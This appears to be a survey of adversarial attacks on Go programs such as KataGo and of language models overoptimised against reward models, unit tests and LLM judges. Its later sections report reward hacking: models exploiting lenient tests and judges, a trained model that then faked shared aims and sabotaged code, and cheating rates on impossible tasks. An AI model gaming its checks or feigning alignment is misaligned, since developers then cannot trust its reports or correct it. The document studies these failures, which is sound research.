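Other researchers have looked for a program's weaknesses by changing the situations it plays in. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, tested TiZero, a program that plays simulated football, by repeatedly altering the starting situation and keeping the versions in which TiZero did much worse than a comparison program. This method can find mistakes that a single adversary would never provoke, although some of the situations might not arise in a real match.

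In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) trained an adversary to remove some of the victim's legal actions, always leaving at least one. The victim kept learning under these restrictions. In the largest of several simplified poker games, it lost an average of 0.09 per hand with all its actions, 0.63 when the removals were random and 3.00 when the adversary chose them. The adversary did best by targeting decisions that came up often and mattered a lot. When both methods removed actions at the same number of decision points in a smaller version of the game, the victim lost 2.32 per hand with the adversary's removals and 1.03 with random ones.

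The same thing happened in a chase across a small grid. The victim averaged 0.70 with all its moves available, 0.04 when moves were removed at random, and −0.58 when the adversary chose which moves to remove. Permanently removing the move "up" did no harm, because the victim found another route.

These losses do not necessarily reveal mistakes by the victim, since a perfect player would also do worse if someone kept taking away its best move. Like Lan and colleagues' method, the attack requires control over the game itself, which an ordinary opponent doesn't have. Kujur's results are more relevant to systems in which an operator or a fault can disable some options.

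## Attempts to repair the Go programs, 2022 to 2026

In the cyclic attack, KataGo surrounds a small group and then loses the ring of stones around it. The fault looked easy to repair, because a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation and KataGo's developers could train it on as many examples of it as they liked. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs: training on hand-written positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of neural network. They froze each repaired program and trained new adversaries against it, usually starting from an old adversary.

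The table gives the new adversaries' win rates by the number of visits (positions searched) that the repaired program used per move. The last column compares the compute used to train the adversary with that used to train the program.

| Program | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no repair | original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
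| KataGo, December 2023, hand-written positions | gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-written positions | retrained cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more positions | larger rings | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | newly trained cyclic | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Vision transformer | retrained cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

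The costs include the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. (The original attack comes to 10% here, and not the 14% that Wang and colleagues gave, because Tseng and colleagues used a higher estimate of KataGo's own training cost.)

### Hand-written positions

From December 2022, KataGo started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. It played these games to the end as usual and learned from the results which groups survived. Go players online found other kinds of ring, the developers added positions with those too, and the share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

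The training worked against the original adversary. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a web page by the attackers, reports that the May 2023 network, playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games against it. But a retrained adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network playing at 4,096 visits. It built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training had left fewer weaknesses, so the attack had to be more precise.

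In February 2024 KataGo's developers added positions from this attack and from the gift attack, described below, to its training. By May the retrained adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's at 512 visits from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which learned to make KataGo build larger rings. It started from an earlier cyclic adversary and needed 293 more GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train the network it beat.

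The larger rings also worked against the December 2023 network. At 65,536 visits they won 35% of games, compared with 27% for the attack designed for that network. The December network therefore already had this weakness, but the earlier adversary had settled on a different one. According to *Positional adversarial training*, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine used a large ring to beat the December network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. The narrower attack had taken him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits.

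### The gift attack

A Go group is safe if it has two eyes, which are enclosed empty points that the opponent cannot fill at the same time. The gift adversary leaves groups on the board that are dead because they lack a second eye, and KataGo then helps them get one.

KataGo has a single stone next to such a group and, for no good reason, places a second stone beside it. The adversary captures both with one stone. KataGo could normally capture that stone straight away, but this would return the board to its position before KataGo placed the second stone. The superko rule forbids repeating an earlier position, so KataGo has to play elsewhere. The adversary then completes the group's second eye, which brings the dead group to life.

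In a sample game on the attackers' page, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. At move 344 it gave away two stones and revived a large group. It was still ahead, but at move 366 it did the same on the other side of the board and lost by 10.5 points.

The gift would have gained KataGo nothing even without the superko rule. KataGo's creator, David Wu, found that the network's raw predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the rule. In a comment on the online post *Beyond the Board*, he suggests that the network overgeneralised. The choice of superko rule almost never affects the best move, and similar shapes come up in ordinary games where the gift does no harm. The mistake takes only two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring. Pelrine managed the gift attack only against KataGo without search, and his attempts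 at 256 and 512 visits failed.

The gift attack does not involve rings, so a perfect repair of KataGo's judgement of rings would not have stopped it. Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so the flaw had gone unnoticed for some time. Tseng and colleagues discovered it when they started an adversary from an early version that had not yet learned to build rings. Most of their other adversaries started from a version that had, which partly explains why so many of the new attacks were cyclic.

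The gift adversary also exploited its own training score. Training games stopped after 900 moves, and the program scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to drag games out to this limit, where an unfinished position might count as a win. Tseng and colleagues began to score these games as losses, worth −1, and the share of games that reached the limit fell from 59% to 22%. But a heavy defeat could score as low as −1.35, so stalling still scored better than losing badly. The stalling stopped when they lowered its score to −1.6.

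### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues started with the June 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic adversary. In each round they retrained KataGo, which played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then retrained the adversary against the new KataGo. AlphaStar's league had worked similarly.

Each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained on. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, so it had kept its old defences while learning new ones. But the ninth adversary, which no version had trained against, won 59% of its games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits. All nine adversaries built rings, which varied in size, position and the shape of the group inside. A person who could defend against one adversary could almost certainly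 defend against all of them.

In rounds five, six and eight, the adversary made little progress against a KataGo that used 16 visits or more. The adversaries in those rounds had probably just got stuck, because the ninth adversary later beat all the earlier versions of KataGo, even at 4,096 visits. An adversary's failure may therefore not mean that a repair has worked, and AlphaStar's exploiters had left the same doubt.

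Another adversary trained against only the final version. It started from the same early, non-cyclic point as the gift adversary but still ended up building rings. *Iterated adversarial training* describes how it gets KataGo to include bamboo joints in the ring. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a two-point gap between them. It is normally a safe connection because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the player can connect at the other. At the end, the adversary threatens to split one of the joints. KataGo connects it, which fills the ring's last liberty, when it could have saved the ring by capturing one of several exposed stones.

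This attack won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original adversary had won 97% at 4,096 visits against the unrepaired program, so the nine rounds had made new attacks harder to find. They also weakened the program, which lost 66% of its games to the June 2022 version it came from, with 4,096 visits on each side. Training the adversaries over the nine rounds took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times the 282 used to retrain KataGo, and this limited how many rounds the researchers could run.

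### A network without convolution

As far as outsiders know, the other programs that lost to cyclic attacks all used convolutional networks, in which each layer computes its values for a point on the board from nearby points. A vision transformer can relate any two points in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play so that it could not learn the weakness from a convolutional program's games.

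The program was estimated to play about as well as the best humans at 32,768 visits. *Vision transformer* reports that it won two of three games against professionals at 65,536 visits. The loss began with a complicated corner opening that other Go programs had also misplayed and that KataGo had learned from hand-made positions.

The original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring at that setting. Most of the 467% in the table is compute used to train the original adversary. The retraining took about 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the 563 used to train the transformer. That was still the highest percentage for any of the new attacks, although a short training run raises this figure for any program.

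### Why the networks misjudge rings

Wu's main explanation is that rings are too rare in self-play, and that what the network learns about ordinary groups does not carry over to them. Fights over rings can vary in the ring's size, eyes and strength of connection, and in the liberties of every group involved. Wu expects any one adversary to find one or two of the resulting flaws, more or less by chance, and then stop searching.

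The results fit this explanation well, since extra training taught KataGo to judge the rings it had seen, but it still misjudged others. Rarity alone does not fully explain the failures, though. In the second repair, nearly a fifth of KataGo's games were against opponents that built rings, and it still lost to the next variation. The network must also generalise poorly from one ring to another.

Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play itself, because a program that plays only itself may never face an opponent that punishes the mistake. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in a small convolutional network trained without self-play, on a million games between strong human players. The original adversary's attack succeeded in 70% of 720 games against this network, all started from positions with a ring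 already on the board. People rarely build such rings either, so this result points to a lack of examples rather than to self-play specifically.

Wu had earlier proposed that convolutional networks evaluate a group by passing information from point to point, and that this method breaks down on large or unusual groups. If a network passed a running count of liberties from each stone to its neighbours, the total would be correct for a chain with two ends, but in a ring the count could return to where it started and include the same liberties twice, making the group appear safer than it is.

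The transformer also misjudged rings, even on an 11 × 11 board, where information does not have far to travel, so convolution is probably not the whole cause. KataGo was never purely local either. Wu explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that one of his first improvements was to let a single layer combine information from the whole board. These results do not rule out the counting error, because a transformer can also learn to count from neighbour to neighbour.

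The type of network seems to affect how often the mistake occurs. When Ju and colleagues mixed transformer layers with convolutional ones, the attack's success rate fell from 70% to 24%. But they did not retrain the adversary against the new network. Training KataGo on hand-written positions had worked even better against the original adversary, and retrained adversaries still beat it.

In the interview, Wu gives an example of how an ordinary rule can fail on a ring. Players usually consider an eye false, meaning it will not protect the group, if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonal to it. But in a shape called the two-headed dragon, where the group loops back on itself, two eyes that look false can be real. People also get this wrong at first, but they usually learn it from a few examples. A network gets little correction for the exceptions once it has learned a rule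 that nearly always works. This explanation also applies to the gift attack, which neither convolution nor miscounted liberties would explain.

### Evidence from Nim and Chomp

Unlike Go, Nim has a formula to check a network against, and AlphaZero-style programs fail to learn the game on large boards. When the heap sizes are written in binary, a position is lost for the player to move only if every column holds an even number of ones. Changing any single digit turns a lost position into a won one, so a network cannot judge a new position by its resemblance to a familiar one, and looking at only some of the digits does not help.

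A second difficulty, according to Zhou and Riis, is that blunders in self-play mislabel some positions. Even a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network doing no better than chance at telling whether a moderately long string has an odd or even number of ones. Self-play starts with random moves, so many of its early labels are wrong, and a network that cannot learn from them keeps producing wrong labels.

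A network may be able to represent good play that it does not learn through self-play. Kong, Ram and Yu tested this in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* using Chomp, in which players take turns biting pieces from a rectangular bar and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. AlphaZero's standard training produced strong but imperfect play. When they added a solver's correct moves to the training, the program made no mistakes in the full test games on a 10 × 11 board and few on a 9 × 10 board. Adding a solver's moves also improved play in Connect Four but did not make it perfect.

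A race to capture a ring resembles Nim in that a single liberty can reverse the result, but the resemblance is limited. KataGo handles most ordinary capturing races well, so it is capable of exact counting, whereas the Nim networks fail on typical positions. Chomp may be the closer parallel, because better training examples removed most of the mistakes in that game. But nobody has a Go solver that could supply the correct moves for every kind of ring.

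### KataGo in 2026

In the interview, which Go Magic adapted from the podcast *All Things Go*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, thanks to the examples added by hand. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many combinations to cover this way.

The largest change since then has been to the network. In July 2026 the KataGo project released version 1.17.0, the first official version to support transformers, and described them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. It began switching self-play to them in late August. The project's updates up to mid-September cover strength and speed but include no results against cyclic or gift adversaries. Its published ratings do not measure resistance to these attacks, because they come from games between KataGo networks, which seldom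 build rings. The two earlier experiments suggest that the new networks may resist old adversaries better, but give little reason to expect them to withstand new ones.

### What a general repair would have to show

All three repaired programs could beat the original adversary nearly every time, but that is weak evidence that the repairs worked. A better test would use adversaries trained after the repair was finished, from several starting points, including some that had never built a ring. If they all failed, the repair would have withstood that much searching, though a longer search might still succeed.

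Tseng and colleagues propose three ways to measure the result. Under the first, a program should not lose games that an amateur could have saved by taking over for a few moves, without knowing what came next. All the repaired programs failed this test. An amateur would have captured the small group inside the ring in time, or would not have offered the gift.

The second measure is the compute needed to train an adversary that wins. Anyone could repeat a program's own training and expect to win half the games against it, so an attack that takes about as much compute reveals no special weakness. The successful attacks on the repaired versions of KataGo took between 5% and 26% of the compute used to train those versions, and less when the attacker started from an existing adversary.

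Third, Tseng and colleagues measured how quickly extra search removes the problem. As a baseline, they gave each program more and more visits against a copy of itself fixed at 512 visits. Every repaired program needed more search to start winning against its strongest adversary than against the copy.

A repair would also have to preserve normal playing strength, which the nine rounds of retraining did not. It should work on kinds of ring that were missing from the training, because a program that needs examples of each kind will always be vulnerable to new kinds.

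Tseng and colleagues also suggest having the program keep learning while its opponents look for weaknesses, a defence that would not need to be general. An adversary that needs a million games against a frozen copy would then have a much harder task, though a person with a new trick could still win the first few games.

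## Language models optimised against learned reward models, 2020 to 2026

No rule determines whether a summary is good or a piece of advice is helpful in the way that the rules of Go determine who wins. To train a language model for such qualities, developers usually optimise it to score highly on a reward model trained on people's choices between answers.

### From human choices to a reward

Developers fit the reward model as Christiano and colleagues did in their Atari experiments, but use pairs of answers to the same prompt instead of pairs of clips. The difference between the two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice. If the reward model scored the preferred answer 2 points higher, it assigned that choice a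 probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If it scored the preferred answer 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and the correction is about seven times as strong. Because only the difference matters, adding 5 points to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change the loss.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-*n* sampling. The language model writes *n* answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This has the same structure as the earlier example of choosing among ten moves, so maximisation bias applies directly.

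The alternative is reinforcement learning. The language model is the policy. It writes an answer, receives the reward model's score at the end, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score, *r*:

*R* = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)).

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training writes answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the starting model does. An answer that training has made 100 times as likely loses 4.6β points. Averaged over the trained model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the starting model:

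KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(*y*|*x*) log(π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)).

Suppose the starting model gives each of two answers half the time, and the trained model gives the first one 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the trained model always gave the first answer, the divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The penalty on this divergence keeps the trained model's answers close to the kind the reward model learned from, where the reward model's scores are most reliable.

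Best-of-*n* sampling has no penalty, but its divergence follows from *n*. Let *v* be the share of the starting model's answers that a given answer outscores. For a single random answer, every value of *v* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For the best of *n*, the probability density is *n*·*v*ⁿ⁻¹. Integrating *n*·*v*ⁿ⁻¹ log(*n*·*v*ⁿ⁻¹) from 0 to 1 gives

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For *n* = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, about 1.84 nats, and for *n* = 1,000 it is only about 5.9 nats. The formula is exact if every answer is rare and has its own score. Otherwise it is an upper limit, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats, however large *n* is.

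### Summaries of Reddit posts

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI, reported the first clear case of overoptimisation in a language model trained against a learned reward model. The team collected about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries and trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words). People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by the posters themselves 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries.

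The researchers then tested how far they could optimise against an earlier reward model. They trained a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, even as the reward model predicted that people would like them more. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

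In nearly all the samples from an overoptimised policy, someone "stubbornly postponees" something, three question marks follow, and the summary ends with a plea such as "pls halp". The policy uses this template for posts about a broken fridge, a secretive girlfriend and a reluctance to take up gymnastics. The summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

Tests of the final reward models suggest that the pleas may have come from a reward-model bias towards requests for advice. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered summary higher about two-thirds of the time. The overoptimised policy had trained against an earlier reward model of the same size, which may have had the same bias. A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model usually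 scored the original higher, but it too favoured length. When people improved a summary by shortening it, this model scored the new version higher only about two-thirds of the time, whereas human judges preferred it about three-quarters of the time.

ROUGE, a standard handwritten measure, counts the words a summary shares with a human reference. When Stiennon and colleagues used it to choose the best of *n* summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their learned reward models.

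### Measuring the rise and fall

Each point on Stiennon and colleagues' curve required new human judgements, so they could test only a few policies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this limit by replacing the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores it treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on nine-tenths of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score of the language model's answers.

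The gold score rose at first and then fell. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, and with the starting model's average score set to zero, it followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

for best-of-*n* sampling, and

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

for reinforcement learning. In both formulas α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly optimisation erodes the gain. Each method has its own values. The second formula fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

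With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-*n* sampling, the curve's slope, α − 2β*d*, reaches zero at *d* = α/(2β) = 2.5, where the score peaks at α²/(4β) = 1.25.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence (nats) | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 1.96 | 1.19 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

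In this example, the first 16 answers bring almost 80% of the possible gain. The gold score falls slowly after its peak and would not return to zero until about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point, and the overoptimised summariser was about 250 nats away. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the score is β*d*. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak would come at about 20 nats, with a score of 1.79.

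Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000. The formula then predicted the results well when they sampled up to 60,000 answers, which is better evidence for it than if they had fitted it to those results afterwards.

The clean curves are averages over many prompts. For the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer a small proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The proxy's top answer out of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Its top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Because the gold model is also a learned reward model, the experiment measures how far a proxy departs from that model, which is not quite the same as how far answers depart from what people want.

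The researchers varied several parts of the set-up:

- **Reward model size.** Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and later. In reinforcement learning α hardly changed with size.
- **Data.** With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Going through the same data four times brought no gain.
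- **Language model size.** A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, since it started from better answers. Both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.
- **KL penalty.** The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend heavily on training settings.

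Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling to reach the same proxy score, so the same divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, a reward model might keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random noise alone would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 3 points above average on the proxy are then, on average, only 1.5 points above average on the gold score. The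 proxy exaggerates how good these answers are, but answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average.

### When a limit on divergence is enough

The KL penalty is based on the assumption that a model close to its starting point can't do much harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the sum of a true value *V* and an error *X*, and shows that whether this assumption holds depends on how common extreme errors are.

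A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. If rewards follow such a distribution, a model can gain an unlimited average reward while diverging very little from the starting model. Suppose that one in 100 million of the starting model's answers triggers a reward-model error worth a million points. A trained model that gives such answers one time in 10,000, and otherwise behaves as before, has a divergence of less than 0.001 nats. Its average reward rises by 100 points, but the true value of its answers hardly changes because 9,999 in every 10,000 are no better or worse than before.

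If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, the reward for the one-in-100-million answer would be only about 5.6 points too high. A model that gave this answer one time in 10,000 would raise its average reward by less than 0.001 points. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit when the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit.

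The result for heavy tails shows that bad policies with high reward and low divergence exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that an ordinary KL penalty would let both reward and divergence grow. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. A model held at that target can still gain reward by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting its other answers get worse. A reward function with an upper bound would prevent reward from growing without limit.

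To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 ordinary answers from a language model were roughly normally distributed, and scores for random strings of tokens showed no clear sign of heavy tails. They also searched directly for strings with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02 points.

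Light tails alone are not sufficient, because the proof also requires the error to be independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption probably fails in practice. Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell without any sign that extreme errors caused the drop, which is consistent with the error not being independent of the true value. For example, a reward model that overrates length makes larger errors on answers that are worse for being too long.

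### How much optimisation the data supports

A developer who limits the divergence still has to choose the limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how it should depend on the number of human comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the policy can diverge by at most *K* nats, and the reward model has learned from *M* comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

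σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The first limit comes from the number of candidates. The best of *n* normally distributed rewards is roughly √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above average, and the divergence *K* is roughly log *n*, so the limit is roughly √(2*K*). The second limit comes from the data, because a policy can't reliably select good answers if no comparison provides information about them. This ceiling is 3.9 standard deviations when *pM* is 1,000 and 5.4 when it is a million. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore justifies increasing the divergence by only about 2.3 nats.

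Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and picked the best of up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score fitted the square root of log *M* (*R*² = 0.992) much better than it fitted *M* itself (0.571). Plain log *M* fitted almost as well (0.990), and slightly better in some runs with noisy labels. The difference in fit between log *M* and its square root was clear only for the larger proxies.

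The experiment used no human labels, and the researchers approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers instead of running it. They increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the results don't show whether more comparisons on the same prompts would help as much.

Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimisation still occurs with these methods, sometimes before the first pass through the comparisons is finished.

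It is unclear whether larger language models are more prone to overoptimisation. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a study in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion under direct alignment methods, but also cites work in which more capable agents exploited badly specified rewards more, earning higher proxy scores and lower true ones. A larger model may drift less because its initial answers are better, but it may also be better at finding flaws in the reward that a smaller model would miss.

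### Several reward models at once

If reward models make different errors, one may overrate an answer that the others don't. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways of combining an ensemble's scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. If three reward models score a bad answer at 1, 1 and 7, the average is 3, so the one error still raises the answer's reward. The lowest score is 1. Using the lowest score avoids rewarding the policy for such errors as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer.

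Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how often that condition holds. They trained five networks from scratch on the same kind of text with different random seeds, then trained each five times on human preferences, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but two models built from different networks picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Their agreement fell further as reinforcement learning moved the language model away from its starting point.

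Ensembles of reward models did better than a single one. In best-of-*n* sampling for summarisation, the summary chosen by a single large reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and to 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately.

Ensembles of reward models did not eliminate overoptimisation, because their members shared some errors. After training for helpfulness, about half of the ensemble-trained model's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries and led the model to copy longer passages from the original. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and led the model to leave out numbers, since a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong. Every member of the ensemble scored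 these changes as improvements. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo similarly shared KataGo's misjudgement of rings, so comparing the three programs' evaluations would not have exposed it.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models score borderline answers differently but can extrapolate in the same wrong direction when answers are very unlike the training data. Overoptimisation can also go unnoticed when the evaluator was trained on the same preferences as the reward models. The researchers judged most results with a larger reward model of this kind, and they found more overoptimisation when they used a language model not trained on those preferences.

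### Unit tests and other automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can check a model's answer. It can compare a solution to a mathematics problem with the known result, or run code against unit tests, which check whether the code gives the expected output for particular inputs. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress in models that reason step by step to training on rewards from such checks. Length and a confident tone don't affect the result of a unit test. But unit tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include, so a model can exploit the gaps, much as the boat-racing agent in CoastRunners exploited a badly specified score.

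*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded solutions from the data used to train a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. In 19.4% of them, the code passed its tests but behaved differently from the correct fix in a case that the bug report described. When language models wrote new tests to catch these differences, 61.9% of those tests also rejected the correct fix.

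A lenient checker does harm only if training pushes a model towards outputs that the checker wrongly accepts. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tested this by training models on deliberately degraded checkers and comparing them with a control trained on the exact reward, which was available for every output. One lenient checker lowered the true reward in every repetition of the experiment, significantly in most, and a second, built differently, lowered it further. The control rules out training itself as the cause.

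At Anthropic, MacDiarmid and Wright (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in some of the coding environments the company used to train its own models. The model learned to cheat, and in other settings it then cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and attempted sabotage, including of the code for the paper. Since the researchers had told the model about the exploits, the experiment doesn't measure how often a model would discover them unaided. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reported some of the same spread from cheating to other misbehaviour outside a company's own training system.

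Finished models still cheat in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, includes coding problems with no legitimate solution. According to the digest *Reward Hacking*, the model cheated on 37.5% of them, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The figures for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. In impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Mythos Preview cheated 13.3% of the time and Opus 4.6 24.0%. These tasks were designed to elicit cheating, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the models cheat in normal use.

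When answers can't be checked automatically, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a language model judge whether an answer meets each one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), scores from the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, rose sharply on medical and scientific questions, while scores from a panel of stronger judges rose much less and levelled off. Among the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met, the share that the panel judged unmet rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The method is conservative, so the true shares may be higher. Using a stronger training judge reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

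Some exploits are easy to stop once someone notices them. In experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, a model in training learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its answers, which confused the language model judging them into passing wrong answers. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on the style of the answer, and they saw no further exploitation. But, as with KataGo's hand-written positions, that result covers only the exploits that training happened to find. A model can also judge its own answers, in which case the judge is no longer a separate network.

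### Reward models compared with self-play

The training set-ups differ in who optimises, what true outcome enters and whether the evaluator changes.

| Training | Who optimises | True outcome in training | Changes to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's self-play | both sides, using one network | the result of every game | continual |
| Adversary against frozen KataGo | the adversary | the result of every game | none in KataGo |
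| Language model, fixed reward model | the language model | human choices made beforehand | none |
| Language model, repeated rounds | the language model | human choices about recent answers | after each round |
| Language model, unit tests | the language model | test results, which may be wrong | only if developers repair the tests |

In self-play, a program can lose a game through an error in its evaluation function if its opponent finds the right reply. A reward model has no opponent to exploit its errors in this way. When it overrates an answer, the language model is rewarded, and nothing in the training loop is penalised for the error. The closest parallel in Go is an adversary trained against a frozen victim, where the adversary can also search for a mistake indefinitely. But the adversary still has to win under the rules of Go, whereas a language model can get a high score without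 giving a good answer.

AlphaZero and a language model trained by reinforcement learning both have a value network that predicts the final result. In AlphaZero, the rules of the game determine that result, and training on it corrects the network after every game. Stiennon and colleagues started their value network as a copy of the reward model and trained it to predict the reward, including the KL penalty. More training made its predictions agree better with the reward model, whether or not the reward model was right. Human judgements could correct only the reward model, and only when the researchers retrained it.

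AlphaZero also needs no penalty for moving away from its starting point. Its first network plays at random, so it should move away, and a win under the rules is still a win however unusual the play. For a language model, the human comparisons are informative mainly about text similar to what the starting model produces.

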